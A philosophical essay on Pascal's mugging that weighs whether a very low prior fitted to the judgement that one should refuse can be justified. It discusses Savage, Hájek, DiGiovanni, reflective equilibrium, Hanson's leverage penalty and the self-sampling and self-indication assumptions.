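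To guarantee a refusal, the defender must also require that credence in a promise, once someone has made it, falls at least as fast as the promise grows. None of the five steps supports this requirement, and so far its only support is the judgement that one should keep one's wallet.

Step 5 has a similar problem. It assumes that adopting the new prior risks nothing, because in a world where the prior is badly wrong, no other method would have worked either. That is plausible if the alternative is a tie among all possible acts. But someone who meets Bostrom's mugger with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ can compare her options. If the mugger is honest, she pays and gains 10¹⁸ happy days, while someone with the fitted prior keeps her 10 livres and misses the happy days because of that prior.

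### What the defender accepts and rejects

Beckstead and Thomas showed that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, non-transitive or timid. A timid theory passes up enormous gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Someone who defends a fitted prior accepts recklessness in principle and relies on her prior to make it harmless. If she learned for certain that the mugger had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering 10¹⁸ happy days, she would pay him.

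Her position therefore lets her distinguish two ways of arguing for a long shot. Someone may offer evidence that an act has a small chance of doing great good, and she will take that evidence seriously. For instance, she can vote in a close election if she has reason to think her chance of deciding it is about one divided by the number of voters. Or someone may tell her that she can't rule a possibility out, so she must give it some probability, and that the stakes are so high that any probability above zero is enough to justify acting. The mugger makes this second argument, and she can answer that her prior for such stakes was already low enough to offset them.

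Another response is to agree that paying is rational and be thankful that people are not always rational. Rationality does sometimes seem to make people worse off. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who intends, at midnight, to drink a mildly harmful toxin the following afternoon. Anyone who forms the intention gets the money in the morning, whether or not she later drinks. A rational person foresees that she will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes, so she cannot form the intention and doesn't get the million.

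Someone who pays the mugger does well by her own standard, unlike the person in Kavka's puzzle, who wanted the money. The payer aimed to maximise her expected utility, not to make a gain likely, and she has succeeded. If paying still seems absurd, the fault must lie in her standard or in the numbers she applied it to, and defenders of a fitted prior think it lies in the numbers.

### Ninety-nine heads in a row

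Everyone already makes assumptions about the world in order to learn from experience. This is the best reply to the objection that it is wishful thinking to assume something about the world because we could not make decisions otherwise.

One apparently modest prior treats all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 coin tosses as equally likely. Suppose the first 99 tosses land heads. That leaves only two possible sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails. They are still equally likely, so the chance of another head is one half. It would be one half after any other 99 results too, so someone with this prior learns nothing about the next toss from the earlier ones, however many she sees.

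Other priors give very different answers.

| Prior before the first toss | Chance of heads on toss 100, after 99 heads |
|---|---|
| Every sequence is equally likely | 50% |
| The coin has some fixed bias, and every bias is equally likely | 100/101, about 99% |
| Each toss has a 99.9% chance of repeating the one before | 99.9% |
| One chance in a million that the coin always lands heads, otherwise every sequence is equally likely | all but certain |

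We cannot tell from the tosses alone which prior was right. The first prior gave 99 heads in a row a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, but it gave every other sequence of 99 tosses the same probability. The run of heads seems like an incredible coincidence only to someone who already believed before the tossing began that orderly sequences were more likely than disorderly ones.

Occam's razor is used here as the principle that simpler hypotheses are more probable before any evidence comes in. It favours the orderly sequences, so anyone who adopts it can learn. We can't justify the razor by its past successes, because expecting them to continue is itself learning from experience, which is what needs justifying. A defence of the razor may have to resemble the five steps. We want to base our decisions on what we observe, so we need to be able to learn. We can learn only if simpler patterns are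 more likely to hold, and if they are not, no other method would have helped us. If usefulness can justify a prior that makes learning possible, it is hard to see why it couldn't justify one that makes choosing possible.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* takes a similarly pragmatic approach to the related problem that our acts may have important consequences we have never thought of. It defends the natural reaction of ignoring the problem, and proposes that we prefer simple, robust arguments to complex, fragile ones.

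Some priors would support such a preference. Suppose the difference in value between two acts that a person might choose between has a mean of zero and a finite standard deviation, σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the difference is N utils or more is then at most σ²/N². If σ is 100 utils, a difference of 10¹⁸ utils has a prior probability of at most 10⁻³², and all differences of that size or larger together contribute at most 10⁻¹⁴ utils to any expectation. This very steep prior follows from an assumption that isn't specific to muggings. But the reason for assuming that σ is finite is again pragmatic, since we can't make much progress without that assumption.

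### How far the analogy goes

Occam's razor makes it possible to learn from experience, and it leaves more to the evidence than a prior chosen to justify refusing Yudkowsky's stranger. To learn from the coin, a person needs to give "always heads" only a very small prior probability. One in a million is ample, and one in 10²⁰ would still have been enough, because 99 heads multiply the odds by about 6 × 10²⁹. But as Good's device showed, no evidence can overcome a prior low enough to justify refusing the stranger, so adopting one means deciding in advance not to believe him.

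A further objection applies to both assumptions. Plenty of priors besides the razor would allow us to learn. A person could favour simple hypotheses about everything except men with pale faces and black clothes, and start out 90% sure that such men keep their promises, however large. She would learn about coins, weather and medicine as well as anybody else, but she would also hand her money to Bostrom's mugger. If the only argument for the razor is that it makes learning possible, we have little reason to prefer it to this gerrymandered prior.

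A defender has no good answer to this and should concede the point. Her critics may be no better off, since many of them use the razor for want of an alternative and cannot justify it either. But the concession weakens the case for the fitted prior more. People who compare the razor with the gerrymandered prior find the gerrymandered one absurd as a view about men in black clothes, however useful it is. That is a direct judgement about what is likely, and it supports the razor. Such judgements may also support a prior low enough to refuse Bostrom's last offer, but not one low enough to refuse Yudkowsky's stranger. The only argument for a prior that low is its usefulness, and the gerrymandered prior shows that usefulness does not single out one prior.

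### Probabilities as a record of choices

Another defence starts from what a probability is. On Savage's account, a person thinks A more probable than B when, forced to choose, she would rather receive a prize if A happens than if B happens. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hájek shows how such comparisons lead to a number. He asks whether rain tomorrow is more or less probable than a win for one of tickets 1 to 60 in a 100-ticket lottery. If rain seems slightly more probable, he tries tickets 1 to 70, and so narrows down his credence.

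Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, and she chooses as though she were using it to maximise expected utility. The axioms are consistency conditions, one of which Savage himself had broken in Allais's example. They ensure that her probabilities obey the usual laws, including Bayes' rule, but they leave her prior almost entirely free. They do not determine how likely she must think rain or sorcery is. They even allow her to give a probability of zero to something she can conceive of. For example, if she picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random, each number has a probability of zero, yet she will pick one of them.

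On this view, someone with a very low prior for the mugger's story is reporting a preference between bets, not claiming to know anything about other dimensions. She might, for example, rather have a prize if a fair coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row than if the mugger is telling the truth. The chance of that many heads is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so her credence in the mugger's story is below that. This bound is far lower than she needs to refuse Bostrom's last offer, but not nearly low enough to refuse Yudkowsky's stranger.

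However, Savage's account does not allow the defender to infer her prior from a single refusal and ignore her other preferences. If she would rather win $100 if the mugger is honest than win $100 if a coin lands heads 59 times in a row, her credence in him is above 10⁻¹⁸. The prize is the same in both bets, so this comparison does not depend on what the mugger has promised. With that credence, she cannot refuse Bostrom's last offer and still maximise expected utility, so she must change her mind about one of the two choices. In practice, few people have firm preferences among bets like these, so she still has room to choose her prior.

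A more serious problem is that Savage's axioms conflict with unlimited utility. He requires a person to have preferences among all possible acts, where an act is any way of attaching outcomes to states of the world, even if nobody could perform it. One such act is a St Petersburg gamble on a fair coin, whose probabilities nobody proposes to lower. A second gamble that pays 1 util more however the coin lands is clearly better. But both have infinite expected utility, so expected utility cannot rank one above the other.

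Savage saw that unbounded utility would allow acts of infinite utility. Theological questions aside, he felt that there were no such acts and thought it reasonable to assume so, so he put a bound on utility. A defender of the fitted prior wants to restrict the probabilities instead. This requires her to leave the St Petersburg gamble out of the acts she compares, which means she needs a theorem other than Savage's to support step 1 of her argument.

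### Whether the choice can rest on the probability

If probabilities only record choices, it is not clear how they can guide choices. People consult their probabilities to decide what to do. Someone who infers her probabilities from what she is going to do has nothing to consult, and she could defend any choice this way.

Suppose Ann refuses Bostrom's last offer and Ben accepts it, though they have the same evidence and utilities. Ann reports a credence of 10⁻²⁰ and Ben reports 10⁻¹⁶, and each choice maximises expected utility given that person's credence. If the credences merely summarise their choices, neither Ann nor Ben has given a reason for choosing as they did.

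Ann can reply that she fits only her starting prior. When she compares two charities, she updates on the evidence for each by Bayes' rule, as anyone else would. She needs a prior to start from, but Savage's axioms do not determine which one, and she knows of no other principle that does. So she chooses a prior with properties she wants, including that a stranger cannot persuade her to hand over her wallet.

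Ann has a good answer to the complaint that her probabilities only restate her refusal and give no guidance. She uses one judgement to fix her prior, and the prior then commits her in many other cases. If the mugger correctly names 20 random digits, she must regard his story as about as likely as not. She must treat a second mugger with the same story and the same evidence just as she treated the first. She must also prefer a prize she wins if a coin lands heads 66 times in a row to the same prize if the mugger is honest. If any of these commitments strikes her as wrong, she has a reason to reconsider.

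However, her reply does not justify the refusal, because Ben can say the same. He also updates by Bayes' rule and had to begin somewhere, and he chose his prior because he wanted never to miss a vast benefit for the sake of 10 livres. Savage's axioms allow both priors. Ann and Ben differ because Ann was convinced that paying is wrong before she chose her prior. Her prior describes that conviction consistently and extends it to similar cases, but any justification must come from the conviction itself or from some further argument. The argument from the possibility of choosing does not favour either prior, since Ben can keep all his expectations finite and still pay.

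Consistency is a weak test in other cases as well. A man might start out so sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten that he barely changes his mind after seeing a million tosses, half of them heads. His bets satisfy the axioms, but he keeps losing money. Most people would say his prior was unreasonable from the start. Nobody can test Ann's prior against a million muggings, so if it is unreasonable in a similar way, we are unlikely to learn that from experience.

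Ann might go further and deny that her figure expresses a belief. She could say that she has no opinion about sorcery accurate to one part in 10²⁰ and has only decided how she will bet. This spares her from claiming knowledge she lacks, but it changes her position. If she believes the chance is nearer 10⁻¹⁶ but bets as though it were 10⁻²⁰, she is no longer maximising expected utility by her own beliefs, and she has revised her decision rule rather than her prior. If she has no belief apart from her betting, she cannot explain her refusal by saying that the mugger is probably lying.

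### Hájek on being dogmatic in practice

Hájek also separates how a person should act from what she may reasonably believe, using the St Petersburg gamble. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey remarked that anyone who offers this gamble is a liar, since he is pretending to have an unlimited bank account. Hájek agrees, but he does not think this removes the paradox. Even a tiny chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so adjusting the probability avoids the paradox only if it is set to exactly zero.

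This leads to what he described to 80,000 Hours as a dilemma between practical and theoretical irrationality. If a person gives the gamble any positive probability, almost all her options have the same infinite expected value, which seems practically irrational. If she gives it zero probability, she treats it as impossible without evidence decisive enough to rule it out, which seems theoretically irrational.

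For everyday decisions, Hájek chooses the second. He thinks one has to be dogmatic "for practical purposes" and give such cases no probability at all. Sometimes one may not even consider them. He has heard a statistician recommend leaving them out of one's model of the world.

Hájek does not regard this as a solution to the paradox, and he explains why by comparing it with a theorem about volume. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved that, in standard mathematics, one can divide a solid ball into pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Somebody once told the physicist Richard Feynman that this could be done with an orange, and Feynman bet that it was nonsense. When he learned that it required infinitely precise cuts, he protested that he had thought they meant a real orange. Hájek understands this reaction but thinks the theorem should still make us worry about our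 theory of measure, even if nobody can make such cuts. Similarly, he is not satisfied with a decision theory that works only because nobody's bank account is large enough.

He has even argued in print for valuing the St Petersburg gamble infinitely. In the version he uses, a game capped at 10 tosses is worth 10, and one capped at 11 is worth 11. The full game is better than every capped game, so no finite value is high enough for it.

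Hájek's dilemma is less severe for the mugging, because refusing any one finite promise requires only a low credence, not zero. Someone can give Bostrom's mugger a credence of 10⁻¹⁸ without treating his story as impossible. But refusing Yudkowsky's stranger requires a credence so close to zero that Hájek's complaint about indecisive evidence applies almost fully.

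## The case that a verdict cannot justify a prior

Critics of the fitted prior hold that choices should follow from beliefs. On their view, a person's decision about the mugger can't show that his story is improbable, however sure she is of her decision.

### Disliking a conclusion is not evidence against it

Suppose a man owns a house by a river, where a flood would do £300,000 of damage. A barrier costing £3,000 a year would prevent this. If he maximises expected value, he should have the barrier whenever the yearly chance of a flood is above 1%. He resents the expense, so he decides that the chance is 0.5% and goes without the barrier. This is a bad way to estimate the chance of a flood, because the cost of a barrier has no bearing on how likely a flood is.

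The person with the fitted prior does the same with the break-even condition. She thinks she should refuse, so she concludes that p(N) is at most c/N. Her critics call this motivated reasoning, because her only reason for being extremely confident that a claim is false is that she dislikes what would follow if it had a chance of being true.

Bayes' rule makes the complaint more precise. She formed her judgement about the wallet at home, before she met any mugger, and would have formed it whether or not the mugger she met later really came from the Seventh Dimension. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her judgement is no evidence about him.

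Justifying a prior by the verdict that one should refuse also makes the prior depend on how much the mugger demands. Suppose Bostrom's mugger promises two women 10¹⁸ happy days each, and one would lose 1 util by handing over her wallet while the other would lose 100. The first can refuse only if her credence is at most 10⁻¹⁸, while the second can refuse at 10⁻¹⁶. If each revises her prior as little as possible, they may end up disagreeing by a factor of 100 about whether the same man is a sorcerer, because one is carrying more money. They could both adopt the lower figure, but it would still be based on the contents of a wallet.

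The charge of wishful thinking is weak as a claim about psychology, because a considered judgement is not a wish. A generous woman might not mind losing the money and still think it foolish to hand it over in return for a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days. Wishful thinking would more likely lead her to believe the mugger.

She can also answer the point about Bayes' rule. She offered her judgement as a guide to which prior a reasonable person would start with, not as evidence about the man, and Bayes' rule does not determine that prior. Her critics therefore need an objection that applies to an unbiased person choosing a prior.

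### DiGiovanni's casino

In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (March 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni imagines asking a clever friend why they spent the weekend playing a dice game at a casino. The friend says that playing just seemed very intuitive. The game was new, so the friend had no past winnings to go on, and the rules were too complicated for working out the odds. But since playing seemed right, the friend gave more probability to outcomes where they won, and then maximised expected value using those probabilities.

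The friend's final calculation may be faultless, but its inputs came from the choice it was supposed to justify. DiGiovanni admits that he is exaggerating, but he thinks an intuition as strong as the one against paying the mugger can lead people into the same kind of mistake. In the mugging case, he criticises people who infer a bound on utility from their refusal to pay. His casino example is even closer to adjusting a prior, since the friend raises a probability until the calculation favours playing, just as the mugger's victim lowers one until it favours refusing.

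He treats a verdict, the judgement that one should choose an act, as a claim to have decisive reasons for choosing it. A reason, in his sense, is a consideration about the situation that makes an act worth choosing, such as that it would certainly have better consequences than the alternative. If someone has decisive reasons, those reasons already justify her choice and her verdict adds nothing, and if she lacks them, her verdict is mistaken. He concludes that a verdict-level intuition gives no direct justification, meaning justification beyond what the reasons provide.

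Juries work in a similar way. Jurors who convict a man are claiming that the evidence proves his guilt, so the prosecutor can't then cite their verdict as further evidence.

DiGiovanni's objection applies to general verdicts as well as particular ones, so it differs from the familiar complaint that people should trust general principles more than their reactions to particular cases. "Never pay a mugger who promises miracles" is a general principle, but it is still a verdict, and DiGiovanni would ask what makes it true. He also allows that a reason may be vague, complicated or specific to one case.

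DiGiovanni finds the same backward step in another debate. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two exact copies of a person must choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate, and as copies they will choose alike. Like many people, DiGiovanni feels strongly that one should cooperate. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, because it holds that a decision-maker is an algorithm running in every copy, so that one's own choice determines what all the copies do. He replies that he seems to be a human, not an algorithm. There may be good independent arguments for the theory's picture of a person, but he argues that the fact that it recommends cooperating is not a reason to adopt it. Someone's preferred choice does not settle what a person is, just as it does not settle what a stranger can do.

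DiGiovanni still finds verdicts useful. The strong sense that one should refuse the mugger prompts a search for what is wrong with paying, and each proposed reason must then be convincing on its own. A very low prior could be such a reason, but only if the grounds for it would persuade someone who had never heard of the mugging.

### Two readings of reflective equilibrium

Defenders of the fitted prior appeal to reflective equilibrium. DiGiovanni thinks people understand this in two ways. On the mutual-support reading, verdicts and principles directly justify each other, and either may be revised. On the search reading, moving back and forth between them is only a practical way to discover reasons. He rejects the first reading and accepts the second, though he would rather call the search something else to avoid confusion.

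DiGiovanni takes mutual support to be the dominant reading of reflective equilibrium, and cites Rechnitzer's 2022 analysis of the trolley problem as an example. Judith Jarvis Thomson considered whether a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and had a strong intuition that he may. Dropping that judgement would have been the easiest way to restore consistency, but Rechnitzer says the method does not allow this at that stage, because the strength of the intuition gives the judgement a high credibility of its own. DiGiovanni denies that a verdict can have this kind of credibility. He holds that a verdict adds nothing to the reasons, even if Thomson might revise it later.

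Someone who fits her prior to her refusal needs the mutual-support reading. On the search reading, the refusal might lead her to look for reasons to doubt the mugger, but she would lower her prior only after finding one, and only by as much as it warranted, so her prior would be derived rather than fitted. Daniels's independence constraint already prevents a fitted prior from further supporting the refusal. If DiGiovanni is right, the refusal doesn't support the prior either.

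### Whose verdicts count

A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay raised another objection. People have different intuitions about what to do, so if verdicts directly justify a decision theory, different people may be justified in accepting different theories. That seems to imply anti-realism, the view that there is no fact, independent of anyone's attitudes, about which choices are rational. The commenter thought anti-realism was plausible but unlikely, and didn't want the method to presuppose it.

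Some people would accept the implication. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, though people can still argue about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a related proposal about ethics, that the moral truth is whatever a person would think in reflective equilibrium. He doubts that working towards that equilibrium is an inquiry in the normal sense, because too little seems to constrain it.

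Anti-realism helps less with priors than with decision rules. Ann, who refuses Bostrom's last offer, and Ben, who accepts it, might both be rational if rationality depends on one's starting points. But one of them will be wrong about the mugger, because he either has his powers or lacks them regardless of anyone's attitudes. Many Bayesians allow reasonable people to start with different priors about such facts. It is stranger to let those priors differ because Ben wants to hand over his wallet and Ann doesn't.

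In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath ask what the method can offer a realist, someone who thinks that moral truths hold whatever anybody believes. They imagine a person who starts out convinced that morality occasionally requires killing at random. He might follow the method perfectly and still hold this belief at the end, but it would not be a reasonable belief. If he were required to begin with reasonable judgements, most of what needs explaining would be how he came to have them before the method began.

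Ben can reach an equilibrium too. A realist who thinks his prior is worse than Ann's must explain why her starting judgement was more reasonable than his, and cannot do so by pointing out that her beliefs now fit together.

### Can a verdict and a prior support each other?

Coherentists reply that this requirement is too strict. They hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, as crossing answers in a crossword do. On their view, no belief has to be justified before the others, so the refusal and the low prior can each make the other more credible.

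DiGiovanni answers that his argument is compatible with coherentism. Reasons might justify one another by cohering, but a verdict can't be part of this mutual justification, because it is only a claim that such reasons exist.

This argument overlooks that a conclusion can support the premises that would explain it. People were sure that 2 + 2 = 4 long before anyone stated axioms for arithmetic, and one reason to accept the axioms is that they imply it. If someone proposed axioms that implied 2 + 2 = 5, people would reject the axioms. DiGiovanni could reply that this is evidence for the axioms but not direct justification. Evidence would be enough for the defender of the fitted prior, but it is harder for her to get, because anyone can check a sum by counting, while nobody has found out whether people who turned down 10¹⁸ happy days were right.

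DiGiovanni's argument is also compatible with foundationalism, the view that some beliefs need no support from others. He illustrates this by giving the friend at the casino a better answer. The game costs $1, and the house pays $3 if a six-sided die lands on an even number. The friend has plenty of money and wants to use any winnings to help others, so each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. The friend assigns each side a probability of 1/6 because it would be arbitrary to favour one. The expected payout is $1.50 for a $1 stake. DiGiovanni thinks this more or less justifies playing, although any step might be mistaken. The explanation can stop at "it would be arbitrary to favour one side" because, in his view, nothing in that thought points to a deeper reason.

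Some philosophers seem to let explanations stop at verdicts too, and DiGiovanni names Michael Huemer as an example. They might compare a strong intuition to seeing a table, which arguably justifies believing that the table is there unless the person has reason to distrust her eyes. DiGiovanni grants this about tables, but points out that someone who sees a table isn't thereby claiming to have reasons for anything.

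His premise that a verdict is only a claim about reasons is open to dispute. Someone might find it obvious that one should not give money for such promises, and deny that this rests on any deeper reason. But even if that entitles her to refuse, it does not by itself entitle her to a low prior, because a refusal that needs no explanation does not particularly need a low probability to explain it.

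### The Moorean reply

G. E. Moore answered sceptics by saying he was more certain that he had hands than that all the premises of their arguments were true. A defender of the fitted prior can argue the same way for refusing the mugger. She may not know which premise is wrong, but she is more certain that she should keep her wallet than that all the premises for paying are true.

Suppose that, before noticing the conflict, she gives each of the four claims a probability and treats them as independent. The probability that all four are true is then 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.48. Once she sees that they can't all be true, she rules out that case and rescales the probabilities of the remaining cases. The probability of the claim about credences, for instance, falls from 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.23.

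| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows without limit | 90% | 81% |
| One should maximise expected utility | 90% | 81% |
| Credence does not shrink as fast as the promise grows | 60% | 23% |
| One should refuse however large the promise | 99% | 98% |

This is the best case for revising the least firm claim. She has changed her opinion about which credences are reasonable, and she remains almost as sure as before that she should refuse. But the result depends on how she ranked the claims. If she had started with 60% confidence in unlimited value and 90% in the claim about credences, her confidence in unlimited value would have fallen to 23%.

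She may also be counting one doubt twice. If she is 99% sure that she should refuse because she thinks the mugger is lying, her verdict already depends on her estimate of his credibility, so the two are not independent. DiGiovanni expects people to refuse even a demonstrably truthful mugger who stakes a utopia on one roll of a trillion-sided die. They would not be refusing out of disbelief. If the two refusals feel alike, the values or the decision rule probably explains both, and a lower prior would not.

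DiGiovanni's example of a Moorean reply concerns charity. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that we are clueless about whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because nobody can weigh the long-term consequences without making arbitrary judgements. Mogensen was nevertheless inclined to reject this conclusion and infer that one of the premises was false. DiGiovanni shares the intuition that the malaria charity is better, and considers what might explain it. One possibility is that the charity's total consequences are better in expectation, which he thinks Mogensen's argument makes implausible. Another is that some of its consequences are better, and that cluelessness about the rest should not override this. DiGiovanni finds the second explanation more defensible, but anyone who accepts it should also become more sceptical of projects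 that aim to improve the distant future.

A person who merely insists on her verdict would miss that implication. The same can happen with the mugging. Lowering the prior and limiting utility both allow her to keep her wallet, but they lead to different choices about other long shots, and her certainty about the wallet isn't enough to choose between them.

### The intuition as evidence of a reason nobody has found

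A more modest reply is that the intuition, though not itself a reason, is a sign that one exists. Similarly, a later court that hasn't seen the jury's evidence can infer from a conviction that the evidence was probably strong.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a sound reason to refuse exists that nobody has yet put into words. She also thinks she is three times as likely to have her strong intuition if there is such a reason as if there isn't. Her intuition then raises the odds that the reason exists from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability from 50% to 75%.

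She cannot tell from the calculation where the reason lies. If she began by dividing the 50% equally between the prior, the values and the decision rule, each started at about 17%. The intuition is equally probable whichever of them contains the reason, so each rises to 25%. She is now more confident that her prior was too high, but she still thinks it three times as likely that it wasn't.

That is far too little to make her refuse Bostrom's mugger. Suppose the right credence in his promise is 10⁻²⁰ if the reason lies in the prior and 10⁻¹⁶ if it doesn't. If she puts 25% on the lower figure, her average credence is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With her values and decision rule unchanged, an offer of 10¹⁸ utils is still worth an expected 75 utils, and she pays. To refuse, she would have to be just over 99% sure of the lower figure. Getting there from 17% would take evidence that favours a reason in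 the prior over one anywhere else by a likelihood ratio of about 500. To refuse Yudkowsky's stranger, she would have to give the higher figure a probability of about one over 3↑↑↑↑3.

DiGiovanni questions whether the likelihood ratio is above 1. A ratio of 3 might mean that strong intuitions of this kind arise in 60% of cases where a sound hidden reason exists and in 20% of cases where none does. Nobody has collected such figures. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the intuition leaves the probability at 50%.

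One could defend the intuition without counting cases if people had learned from plenty of feedback on similar problems. DiGiovanni thinks they have when the reasons behind an intuition are easy to articulate, because people soon see what prompted their reaction to a puzzle. They get much weaker feedback on reasons that stay hidden for years, and he can't think of many examples of such reasons. Once someone has examined the obvious candidate reasons, DiGiovanni does not expect the intuition to contain "further dormant wisdom".

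He also hasn't seen anyone cite a record showing that their intuitions about missing reasons usually turned out to be right. He would change his mind in response to well-designed studies, and he suggests that people who tracked such guesses might become better at philosophy. Without such evidence, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats a verdict as strong evidence.

Almost everyone has heard extravagant promises from strangers, and those who paid have usually regretted it. This experience supports a low credence in the mugger's promise, but the reason is easy to state, and no number of ordinary swindles could show that the chance is below 10⁻¹⁸. DiGiovanni thinks there are plausibly good reasons not to pay in realistic cases, such as the incentive paying would give other muggers. If he came to reject those reasons, he might still keep his money, but he would admit that he was being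 irrational.

### What else the argument would rule out

DiGiovanni's argument also threatens judgements other than verdicts about single cases. He thinks values and beliefs justify preferences, which in turn justify choices. Many standard arguments in decision theory run the other way. In a money pump, for example, a person with certain preferences would accept each trade in a series that leaves her with less than she started with. In a Dutch book, a person with certain credences is offered bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee her a loss. Philosophers use these cases to argue that such preferences or credences are irrational.

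DiGiovanni objects that a bad pattern of choices does not show what is wrong with the values and beliefs behind any single choice. He accepts that this objection would arguably undermine most money-pump and Dutch-book arguments. He also rejects the orthodox method of constructing a utility function from a person's preferences among gambles. Savage also derives probabilities from preferences, so anyone who shares DiGiovanni's view of justification can't regard a prior as a mere record of choices.

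A defender of the fitted prior can therefore fairly reply that many of her critics accept expected utility theory because they find it obvious that a rational person's choices meet certain conditions. She can ask why the obviousness of refusing the mugger can't help to justify a prior if the obviousness of those conditions can justify a whole theory of choice. DiGiovanni can answer consistently because he gives up both kinds of argument. A critic who relies on money pumps has to explain why judgements about patterns of choice should count when those about single choices don't.

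### Verdicts as noisy data

Nick Beckstead takes a middle course in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He compares moral theorising to drawing a curve through measurements that contain errors. A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through ten slightly inaccurate measurements of a straight-line relationship, but it will usually predict the eleventh worse than a straight line would, because it has reproduced the errors along with the pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting. In Beckstead's view, intuitions about cases are also noisy data, and the more error we expect in them, the more weight we should give to simplicity and other general virtues of a theory.

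DiGiovanni objects to fitting a theory to verdicts, even if one admits the verdicts are fallible. Beckstead lets verdicts count for or against a theory, but he allows that the best available theory may conflict with some of them. On his approach, the judgement against paying the mugger could lend some support to a low prior, but a person should not accept an otherwise implausible prior just to accommodate that judgement.

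The fitted prior does poorly by this standard. Many curves of the form k/Nᵃ fit her refusal, and others would have fitted the opposite judgement equally well, so finding one that permits refusal is no evidence that it is right. She would have better evidence if the k and a she chose for the mugger also gave credences that seemed right for lotteries, vaccines and strangers who promise $20.

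## Low priors from the rarity of great influence

These criticisms would not apply to a prior derived independently of whether to hand over the wallet. The leading attempt to derive one is Robin Hanson's suggestion that few people can ever be in a position to decide the fates of a vast number. Yudkowsky calls the resulting reduction in the prior a leverage penalty. If Hanson's argument is sound, credence in a promise is inversely proportional to the size of the promise.

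Hanson, an economist, made the suggestion in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Other readers had proposed a low prior for any scenario in which many people come to harm. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such scenarios correlate only weakly with what any random person claims to be able to cause. Yudkowsky at first took this for another arbitrary penalty on large numbers, but changed his mind when he realized that 3↑↑↑↑3 people cannot all have sole control over one another's existence.

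### Deriving the penalty

Suppose a world contains N people, and the fates of all of them hang on k of their number. A person picked at random is one of the k with probability k/N. If she is, her choice affects N lives, so the probability times the benefit is

k/N × N = k lives

The mugger can raise N as high as he likes without changing this product. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging states the rule as a roughly 1 in 10ⁿ chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people.

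This simple version assumes that everybody in the world is at stake. Yudkowsky (2013) gave a more general version in *Pascal's Muggle*. He counts people as solely responsible for an event only if the causal chain leading to it runs through no more than 10 people's decisions. He also assumes that no more than about 10 such events can settle any one person's fate. At most 10 × 10 = 100 people are then responsible for each person's fate, so he concludes that a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100/X chance of being responsible for the fates of X people.

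One can check his figure by counting the pairs of a decider and a person whose fate she helps to settle. A population of N people has at most 100N such pairs. Anyone who helps to settle the fates of X people is the decider in X pairs, so at most 100N/X people can have that much power. That is at most 100/X of the population, whatever the value of N.

A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* offered a counterexample in which great influence is fairly common. The mugger runs an enormous number of simulated civilisations, one after another. In each, he makes an offer to a few carefully selected people, perhaps one in a billion. Anyone who pays him $5 will spare one person in each of the next googolplex simulations a speck of dust in the eye. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Most people refuse, so googolplexes of people get dust in their eyes.

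The ledger shows that this counterexample needs lives in which an unlimited amount is at stake, but Yudkowsky's derivation assumes there are none. Once the series has run long enough, each new simulation comes after at least a googolplex of refused offers, and each refusal adds a speck. Those specks have to land on a population of a few billion, and no human life is long enough to contain its share.

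### Picking oneself at random

The ledger shows what share of people have great influence. To turn that share into a credence, a person has to reason as though she were selected at random from everyone in the scenario. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption. Its main rival, the self-indication assumption, also weights each possible world in proportion to the number of observers in it, on the ground that a person is more likely to exist in a world with more observers.

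Whether the penalty works depends on the choice between them. Suppose a coin toss determines how many people wake up in a building with numbered rooms. If it lands heads, one person wakes in room 1, and if tails, N people wake in rooms 1 to N. In either case, room 1 contains a button that gives everybody in the building a happy day. A woman wakes and sees the number 1 on her door.

On the self-sampling assumption, she thought heads and tails equally likely before she looked at her door number. She was certain to see the number 1 if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1/N chance of seeing it if the coin landed tails, so the odds against tails are now N to 1. On the self-indication assumption, she began by thinking tails N times as likely as heads, because N times as many people would wake. Seeing the number 1 reduces those odds by a factor of N, which makes them even.

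| People if tails | Chance of tails, self-sampling | Happy days expected from tails | Chance of tails, self-indication | Happy days expected from tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | about 1 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | about 1 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |

The mugger's victim is in the same position as the woman in room 1. Let P be the small prior probability that a world like the one the mugger describes exists. With self-sampling, her credence that she is one of its deciders is about P × k/N. With self-indication, it is about P × N × k/N, which is P × k, because the extra factor of N cancels the 1/N penalty. The expected benefit is then P × k × N, which the mugger can again make as large as he likes by naming a larger number.

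One participant in the discussion of *Pascal's Muggle* said that Hanson himself accepts self-indication. On that view, a world gains weight if it contains many copies of a person with Hanson's experiences. A world where only one person has those experiences, and holds the fates of 3↑↑↑↑3 others, neither gains nor loses weight, so the mugger's story keeps the probability it had before anyone counted people.

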